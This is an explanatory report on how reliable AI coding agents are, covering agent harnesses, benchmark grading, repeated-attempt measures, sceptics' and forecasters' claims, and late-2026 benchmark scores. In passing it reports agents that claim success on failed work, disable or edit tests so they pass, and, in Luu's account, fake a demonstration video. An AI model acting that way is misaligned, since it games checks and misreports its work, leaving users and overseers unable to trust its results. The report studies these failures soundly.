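# How reliable AI systems are at writing code and technical reasoning, and what that means for technical threats

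## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable at writing code?

A large language model (a "model" for short) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. Computer programs are text, and programmers now use models to write code, repair it and work through technical problems. People disagree about how reliable the results are. Many think models make too many mistakes for serious work, and some conclude that near-term systems cannot pose much of a threat in technical fields such as hacking. People well beyond programming also worry about mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most frequently mentioned concern about AI.

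"Unreliable" covers several different complaints, though, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how these systems produce code and how researchers grade it.

### From predicted text to a finished bug fix

A model writes code one token at a time. Software first converts the request (the prompt) into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or fragments of words. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This choice usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different code when it is run again.

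A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and manages the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the harness queries the model, the model outputs either a request to use a tool or a message to the user. If it outputs a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

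Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. To start work on this bug, the harness puts the bug report (the issue) and a list of tools into the prompt. The model requests the files that handle logins, and the harness adds their contents to the prompt. The model then produces an edit, perhaps a line that rejects an empty password before comparing it with anything, and the harness writes the edit to disk. Next, the model requests a run of the project's tests. If one fails, the harness adds the error message to the prompt, and the model can use it in the next edit. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message, such as "Empty passwords no longer work".

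The model generates that closing message by prediction, just as it generated everything before it. The basic loop does not check the message against the state of the code, which is one reason agents can report success on work that has failed.

The harness, the software around the model, can also affect results substantially. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Mistral's coding model Devstral-2 on the same 500 tasks in two harnesses. It succeeded in 63.5% of attempts with a minimal harness and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. A failure attributed to the model may therefore be due to the harness. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works along with practitioners' records and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

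### How a benchmark grades the fix

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading, which lets researchers compare systems. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most coding benchmarks still follow. It started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests before and after each human fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

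The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. When it stops, a grading program runs two groups of tests on the result. The first group fails on the old code and should now pass. The second group passed on the old code and must still pass, to check that the change has broken nothing else. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the agent sees neither group, which is why they are called hidden tests. In Anthropic's example of the login bug, one test tries an empty password and another tries a null value, meaning no password at all. An agent that handled only the empty password could pass every test it wrote and still fail the task.

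This kind of grading takes little effort and leaves little to opinion. But it checks only what the tests cover, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* points out that a conceptually correct fix may fail because the agent renamed a method that the tests call. Some newer benchmarks put more effort into the grader. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), practising engineers wrote 100 tasks from scratch and kept their own solutions where the agent could not read them. The team accepted a task only if its grader gave the engineer's solution full marks and the untouched code zero. Even then, a score can mislead if the answers were in the model's training data (contamination) or if the agent found a way to pass without doing the intended work (reward hacking).

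The early scores are out of date. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems they wrote by hand. The best version of their basic Codex model (an earlier system than today's Codex agent) solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem. On the first SWE-bench in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. On SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, the leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*.

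### Sometimes, or every time

A benchmark score is usually a solve rate, the share of attempts that complete the whole task. It combines two properties that matter to different people: capability, which is whether a system can do a task at least sometimes, and reliability, which is whether it does the task every time or reports when it has failed.

Researchers separate the two by running each task repeatedly. Pass@k is the share of tasks a system solves at least once in k attempts. All-k success, which papers write as pass^k, is the share it solves in all k attempts. If a system has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and every time with probability pᵏ.

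Suppose p is 70% and k is five. All five attempts fail with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, so the agent succeeds at least once about 99.8% of the time. The same agent succeeds on all five attempts only about 16.8% of the time (0.7⁵).

The example holds for a single task, or for a set of tasks that are all equally hard for the agent. Real tasks vary in difficulty. An agent solves some on every attempt and others never, and an average hides the difference. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that attempts are independent only given the task's own chance of success. Evaluators have to calculate each measure task by task and then average the results, because putting the average solve rate into the formula generally gives a different number. Bjarnason and colleagues ran every task ten times, and their measurements show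 how large the difference is.

| Case | Solve rate | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 70% chance | 70% | 99.8% | 16.8% |
| 70% of tasks always solved, the rest never | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Devstral-2, if every task had the same chance | 63.5% | 99.4% | 10.3% |
| Devstral-2, as Bjarnason and colleagues measured it | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Devstral-2 falls well between the two extremes. Retrying rescued far fewer tasks than the simple formula predicts, and the agent was far more consistent than it predicts. Raising the 63.5% solve rate to the fifth power gives about a 10% chance of succeeding five times in a row, but the actual rate was nearly five times higher.

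A model's reliability can vary enormously between tasks. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems that Codex solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. On the hardest, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one correct program. The model was capable of solving that problem in a thin sense, but was too unreliable for users to depend on it.

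A rare success is useful only if someone can recognise it. Chen and colleagues tested this with an improved version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to pick out a correct attempt, but only 44.5% when they picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. So a good verifier (the program or procedure that decides whether a piece of work is correct) can turn capability into dependable output, though this takes extra attempts. This is why pass@k became the usual measure for code, where tests are often available. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced all-k success for work in which every customer needs the right outcome.

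The two measures can rank current systems differently. In October 2026, Vrdoljak and colleagues gave seven models five runs at each of their 100 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and on all five runs for 9. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the counts were 36 and 15. Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore be the better choice for someone who can check several attempts, and GPT-6 Astra for someone who needs the only attempt to be right. The team selected these tasks because they were hard for the leading models, so the low counts are a poor guide to everyday work. There was also a gap on *SWE Atlas* (2026), where scores fell by a factor of two to three when models had to succeed on all three attempts instead of at least one.

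The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time eventually narrows as systems become more capable. A system that succeeds on 99% of attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The distinction matters most for tasks near the limit of what a system can do.

### Four things "unreliable" can mean

The most obvious way for an AI system to be unreliable at writing code is to get the answer wrong. For example, an agent might finish its work on a login page that still admits people without a password. The solve rate measures this kind of failure directly. A system that is wrong in the same way every time is at least predictable, and its users soon learn which tasks not to give it. On one task in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, which involved exporting circuits from a compiler, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7% of the available credit.

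Inconsistent answers are harder to plan around than consistent ones. Bjarnason and colleagues traced two runs in which Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, was asked to add a method to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. The researchers had set the "temperature" to zero, which should remove chance by making the software always choose the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

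An agent can be consistent without being useful. On the scale that Rabanser and colleagues use, an agent is perfectly consistent on a task if it always solves it or always fails it, and its score is zero if it succeeds half the time. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that overall reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose a good deal. Their tasks were general assistance and customer service, so we can only suspect that the same is true of programming.

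False reports of success make other failures more harmful, because they give the user no reason to check for problems. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent says from the outcome. For example, a travel agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In a programming example from Jarmak, one model submitted work in 100% of its trials and solved 44% of them. Submitting work is weaker than explicitly claiming success, but the submissions didn't show the user which 56% had failed.

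An agent's stated confidence helps identify its failures only if it is higher on the tasks that succeed than on those that fail. Rabanser and colleagues call this discrimination and distinguish it from calibration, which means that tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed 80% of the time. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for finding the failures. Calibration had improved noticeably in the recent models they tested, while discrimination had generally improved in customer service but not in general assistance. They argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant when a person checks its work and still be unacceptable when it acts alone.

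Hidden tests are least suited to detecting code that works but is of poor quality. A fix for the login bug might pass them all while repeating the same check in six places, each of which the next programmer would have to change. Vrdoljak and colleagues tried to capture part of this with rules modelled on what a maintainer would refuse to accept, and about one run in ten lost credit under them. Some of those agents had edited the project's own tests to make them pass, and others had broken a property that the request said to preserve. The clearest case of behaviour that would have earned credit under ordinary tests came from a task about cancelling queued jobs, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

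## Who says AI cannot be relied on for code, and how have earlier claims fared?

People who distrust AI-written code usually hold at least one of four views: that models match patterns instead of reasoning, that their code is badly engineered, that benchmarks exaggerate their ability, and that systems this unreliable pose no serious danger in the near future. These views often appear together, but each has to be judged on different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

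### "Models match patterns and do not reason"

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes what models do as "universal approximate retrieval". In Kambhampati's account, a model rebuilds a likely answer word by word from its training text, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model's answer to a planning problem can then look like a plan because the training text contains so many plans. One way to test this account is to make retrieval harder without changing the problem and see whether the model still solves it.

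In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argue that models can't make or check plans on their own, but are useful for proposing plans that a separate, trustworthy program then accepts or rejects. Programmers already work this way when they have good tests, so models could be dependable for code even if Kambhampati is right about reasoning.

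Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, puts more weight on how they fail when a familiar problem gets bigger. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with a few discs but not with many. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus says models have "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization" and cites a newer experiment from Tufts University. A hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program solved a three-block version of the puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural system. The hybrid also solved 78% of attempts at a four-block version it had not encountered before, while the neural systems solved none. Those neural systems were models for controlling robots, though, and the contrast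 is less clear for a coding agent, which can write a conventional program for the puzzle and run it.

### "AI code is poor engineering"

The programmer George Hotz, who runs the companies comma.ai and tinygrad, spent six months trying coding agents. In May 2026 he wrote in *The Eternal Sloptember*, on his blog the singularity is nearer, that adopting them would be among the most costly mistakes in the history of software. He argues that a better statistical imitation of programming still produces broken code, but with faults that are harder to spot. The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"* adds his example of models that disable a failing test and then report that all the tests passed. Hotz thinks large organisations are most exposed, because their weaker programmers will not notice the faults. He softened his position within a month. According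 to Augment Code, which sells coding tools, he accepted in an essay of 21 June that models are useful now but denied that the productivity gains are as large as vendors claim.

Some heavy users of agents have similar complaints. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who joined Anthropic in May 2026, believes that people who use agents well can become more than ten times as productive, but he also calls the code bloated, repetitive and "really gross", as The Decoder reports. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex to reproduce a bug. Codex returned a convincing video of the feature working before a particular change and failing after it. When Luu tried the same steps by hand, it became clear that Codex had faked the video in an artificial browser. Luu still went on to use agents heavily, and values them especially for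 testing.

Marcus adds that debugging takes up most of a developer's time, and points to a Microsoft study in which AI had trouble doing it reliably. But when a reader urged him to dismiss the tools, he replied that it would be "intellectually dishonest" to say they have no value for coders.

### "Benchmarks overstate what models can do"

Much of this argument concerns one graph from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It shows each model's time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. Time horizons have grown exponentially, and many people treat the graph as a forecast.

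Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), praise the care taken with the tasks but say the graph's vertical axis makes little sense. They argue that someone could collect two sets of questions on which GPT-4 scores 50%, one with questions that take people 30 seconds and one with questions that take them 20 minutes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic, that some of their solutions are public, and that METR timed too few people. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), uses records of work inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks AI dependably completes are far shorter than the graph implies. Naam still calls the systems' abilities impressive.

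### "Systems this unreliable are no near-term danger"

The best argument for this view is that small errors compound over long tasks. Marcus quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making this point about a 1% error rate over a plan of 5,000 steps. If every step fails independently with probability 1%, and one uncorrected error ruins the plan, an agent has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and effectively no chance of getting through 5,000. Under these assumptions, any long harmful project would almost certainly fail.

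The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that errors stay uncorrected. If the agent notices and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.01% per step, and the chance of completing all 5,000 steps rises to about 61%. An agent's recovery rate therefore matters as much as its error rate.

In published essays, sceptics more often argue that AI will not soon transform the world. Hotz denies that current models lead to superintelligence. Lunt thought *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was "way off", and made forecasts against it in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that AI has improved very fast but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. The phrase "normal technology" comes from a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over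 decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Even if all these sceptics are right, AI could still help a criminal break into a hospital's network next month.

### Why the four views come apart

A model that only matches patterns, producing a login page by recombining the thousands in its training data, may still produce an excellent page. Another model might reason its way to a page that works but is hard to maintain. Even if benchmarks exaggerated both models' abilities tenfold, real ability would still be growing as fast as the scores suggest, provided the exaggeration stayed constant.

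Poor engineering can also be dangerous, because a page that lets unauthorized users in is both unreliable and harmful. Marcus himself has written an essay called "LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare".

### The case for expecting more

Researchers who expect AI to take over programming generally acknowledge that it makes mistakes. The Decoder reports that an OpenAI developer known as "roon" expects errors serious enough to take down entire systems, and thinks they will be hard to find but eventually fixed. The optimists argue that agents can already complete many long tasks, and that mistakes matter less when the work is easy to check.

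METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications. The results were imperfect, but each project would have taken a person weeks or months.

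Cotra then argues that very long tasks may not pose a new kind of difficulty. A year-long project nearly always consists of smaller pieces, unlike an hour of debugging, which can't usefully be divided among five people. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and hand the pieces to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But agents are cheap to run, can persist at tedious work, and could keep far more detailed records than a human team would.

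*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes a bolder forecast about a narrower kind of work. It predicts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. This is close to Kambhampati's combination of a fallible generator and a sound verifier, but the post predicts that it can achieve much more.

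The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has tried to estimate when AI could replace programmers at a leading AI company. It defines this milestone as the point at which the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a simple version of the calculation (AI Futures Project, 2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers at these companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, putting the milestone in spring 2028. The starting point and the growth rate both draw on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who the group suspects overestimate how much AI helps them.

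*Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months. But the amount of code AI writes can overstate its value. METR (2026) suggests that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job, and that much of it may be low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

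### Forecasts that have come due

Some people on both sides have made forecasts precise enough to grade. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's scenario with what happened. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checks a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

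| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: share of code written by AI | 90% in three to six months | About 50% of merged code at Anthropic after seven months | Redwood Research |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real projects) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| Survey of forecasters: SWE-bench Verified | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% | AI Futures Project |
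| Survey of forecasters: Cybench (hacking) | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Todd, 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd |
| Todd, 2025: FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Cotra, January 2026: longest 50% time horizon | 24 hours by end of 2026 | About 12 hours by early March 2026 | Cotra |

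Amodei's prediction missed its deadline, even if it applied only to Anthropic. He later told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within the company, then narrowed this to "many teams". Redwood Research concluded that only a minority of teams had reached 90%, and expected the company as a whole to get there 9 to 15 months after the prediction. As he predicted, the share kept rising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share is weak evidence of reliability, since it does not show how many attempts people rejected or repaired before merging. Redwood guessed that even at 90%, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

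*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred. Early in 2026, its authors estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. By August they had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the later one excludes the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench forecast that missed.

Cotra's forecast quickly went wrong in the opposite direction: it was too low. In January 2026 the leading model had a time horizon of just under five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she raised her estimate to 24 because progress might have sped up. On 5 March she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The measurement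 that changed her mind, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, was rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A year earlier she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast for 2025.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI experts, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts. Todd says that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who foresaw AI's advance in mathematics, and that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

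Judgements about everyday programming have also become outdated quickly. Karpathy said in autumn 2025 that agents did not work, but changed his mind within months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) places the turning point in November 2025, "when coding agents got really good".

### How much weight the record can bear

Todd found that superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise within six months arrives in six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction of 90% fits this reasonably well.

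The failed forecasts are weaker evidence against sceptics than their number suggests, because they were not all independent. Todd traces many of his own misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. He and others assumed something in between, and the faster progress continued. Forecasters also expected too much of AI at fixing bugs in 2025 and too little of it at hacking, so progress at ordinary programming was a poor guide to progress at breaking into systems.

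Most of these forecasts were also about benchmark scores. If Witkin and Naam are right, a forecaster could predict every score correctly and still be badly wrong about how dependably AI does real work. Forecasters were also too cautious about revenue, which is a measure separate from benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But customers will pay for a tool whose work they have to check, so revenue is better evidence that AI is useful than that it is reliable. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now, which supports Hanania's distinction between rapid improvement and a transformed world.

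Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. When Cotra scored her predictions again in August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but AI was still nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, a task where she expected weak reliability and judgement to be a serious obstacle. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice organisation, gives training as one reason for the unevenness. It suggests that any improvement in agents' ability to work alone comes from Anthropic training them on that kind of task, not from reasoning skill carrying over by itself.

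The record justifies suspicion of anyone who says AI will be unable to do something for years simply because it fails at it today, but it gives much less reason to defer to any particular forecaster. The State of AI Report, which publicly grades its own predictions each year, counts 33 of 69 as clearly correct. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%.

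## How well do current systems score on coding benchmarks?

By late 2026, the leading models solved nearly every task on the older coding benchmarks and scored between about 50% and 75% on most of the newer ones. Scores on the newer benchmarks are lower partly because benchmark designers look for tasks that current models often fail.

Developers usually publish scores when they release a model. R&D World (2026) collected them for the leading models of June, and its *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) covers work in a command-line terminal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with strong safeguards against misuse on Fable. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists many results from Fable's model card, the document a developer publishes about a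 new model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Fable's score on FrontierSWE, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the first results on MirrorCode. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and Vrdoljak and colleagues ran the models themselves. All the dates below are in 2026.

| Benchmark | What one task asks for | Best score | Model and date | Reported by |
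|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported bug in a Python project | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5, June | R&D World |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make a longer change to an actively maintained project | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5, June | R&D World |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | The same, after repairs to the tasks | 99.4% | Claude Opus 5, October | Dan and colleagues |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete a job in a command-line terminal | 91.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, June | R&D World |
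| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | The same, with harder jobs | 67.6% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | thezvi |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Make an original change that no project has merged | 74.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | thezvi |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Work on a very large, open-ended problem | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2, November | Hindustan Times |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Carry out an engineer's change request in a large codebase | 67.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, October | Vrdoljak and colleagues |
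| MirrorCode | Rebuild a program without its source code | 56% | Claude Opus 4.7, at launch | The Decoder |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program without its source code | 91.2% (measure not stated) | Claude Opus 5.5, by November | thezvi |

These scores are not all on the same scale, because FrontierSWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE give partial credit for incomplete work, while the SWE-bench family counts only complete solutions. A gap of a few points between rival models also means little when different companies ran the tests. For example, OpenAI's figure for Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 78.9%, while Anthropic's, from a different harness, was 82.7%.

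The harness may matter less for the strongest models than it did for Devstral-2, whose solve rate nearly halved when Bjarnason and colleagues switched harnesses. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in three harnesses each. The solve rate varied by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were already solving more than 95% of the tasks, so a better harness could not have raised their scores much.

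OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is missing from the table. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, at about a fifth of the cost. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* gives scores on the same benchmark of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%.

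### How a benchmark wears out

A benchmark saturates when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Someone then writes harder tasks, the scores drop, and the process starts again.

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. It stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but by June the best score on Pro had reached 80.3%. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

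Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.0% on Pro. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, treats gaps like this as a measure of how much Verified, the older benchmark, inflated scores. But faults in Pro probably explain part of the gap. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of Pro's 731 tasks, and on the 642 that remained, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% and Claude Opus 5 failed only four. Both models are newer than Fable 5, so some of the rise must come from better models.

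The repaired benchmark was therefore nearly saturated when it was released. Its makers argue that it is still useful for comparing cheaper systems, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 87.2%. They say it can also help catch faults in a new product, because a failure on a task that every recent system solves is worth investigating.

Scores on Terminal-Bench dropped when its tasks became harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on version 2.1 but 37.3% on version 4.0, which MindStudio, a software vendor, describes as long, messy work with many steps. GPT-6 Astra reached about 57.9% on version 4.0, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67.6%.

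DeepSWE is meant to avoid relying on public bug fixes, which models may have seen in training. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, it has 113 original tasks across 91 projects, with handwritten tests, and gives every model the same single tool. At the start of October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 still all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on version 1.1.

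So a benchmark can stop separating the leaders well before they reach 100%. The remaining tasks may be too hard for all four models, or some may be faulty, and the scores alone don't show which. The order within such a group is also unstable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 74.2%, which would have put it first instead of third. DeepSWE still separates weaker systems. In the same report, Kimi K3 scores 68.0% and Qwen 3.8 Max scores 51.0%.

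### Rebuilding whole programs

ProgramBench and MirrorCode require an agent to recreate a whole program, which is a larger task than changing a small part of a working program to fix a bug. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but it cannot see the code or use the internet. It has to write new code that behaves the same way. For example, if the original converts files from one format to another, the agent can give it files and study the output to work out the rules.

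*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets 200 such tasks, with programs ranging from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and the video software FFmpeg. The median original program had 8,635 lines of code. None of the nine models tested in May 2026 rebuilt any program well enough to pass all its hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

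The same model scored 56% on MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR. MirrorCode is just as strict, since the new program's output must match the original's exactly on every test.

Part of the difference probably comes from how much work the agents did. Yang and colleagues allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per program, but Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after an average of 93 calls to the model, which cost $3.81. GPT 5.4 stopped after 16 calls, which cost $0.33. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 spent 14 hours and $251 on one program, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

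MirrorCode agents also get more feedback. According to Epoch AI, they can run their code against visible tests as often as they like, while about a third of the tests stay hidden to catch programs that merely store the expected answers. An agent on ProgramBench has to write its own tests, and may stop because it has not found its mistakes. The two benchmarks also use different programs, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

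All-or-nothing grading can hide how close an agent came to solving a task. Epoch AI estimates that gotree, a program with about 16,000 lines of code, would take an engineer without AI between two and 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests, but they did not count as solving the task because they failed on a rare case in a little-used command, which most users would never notice. However, Yang and colleagues warn that one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so they use the share of tests passed only to compare models.

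Their warning matters for the latest ProgramBench scores. thezvi lists 91.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 87.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.6% for Claude Fable 5.2, but does not say what the percentages measure. If they are the average share of tests passed, the share of programs that are completely right could be much smaller. The scores therefore can't be compared directly with the zero from May.

### A hundred tasks written by engineers

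ExpertCrowd-SWE comes from Toptal, a firm that supplies freelance engineers to companies. Vrdoljak and colleagues asked engineers to write change requests for codebases they knew well, like those a senior colleague might hand over. The engineers had to describe what they wanted without explaining how to do it. Each task had to be hard because of the reasoning involved, not because the request left out a fact the agent needed. The median request was 148 words long, and the median solution added or removed 471 lines of code.

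Each task has its own list of criteria, with weights that add up to 1. The grader gives each criterion a mark between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Two further rules stop an agent from getting a high score for work a maintainer would reject. If the change lacks something essential, the grader caps the score, for example at 0.60. If the agent does something unacceptable, such as editing the project's own tests, the grader gives a zero.

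Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a database search and meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria. It would normally score 0.90. If the missed criterion was that the search must still return the right records, the author might have marked it as essential, and the score would fall to 0.60. If the agent had also rewritten a test to hide the problem, it would score zero. These rules lowered Claude Opus 5.5's overall score by 3.7 points and GPT-6 Astra's by 2.9, without changing the ranking.

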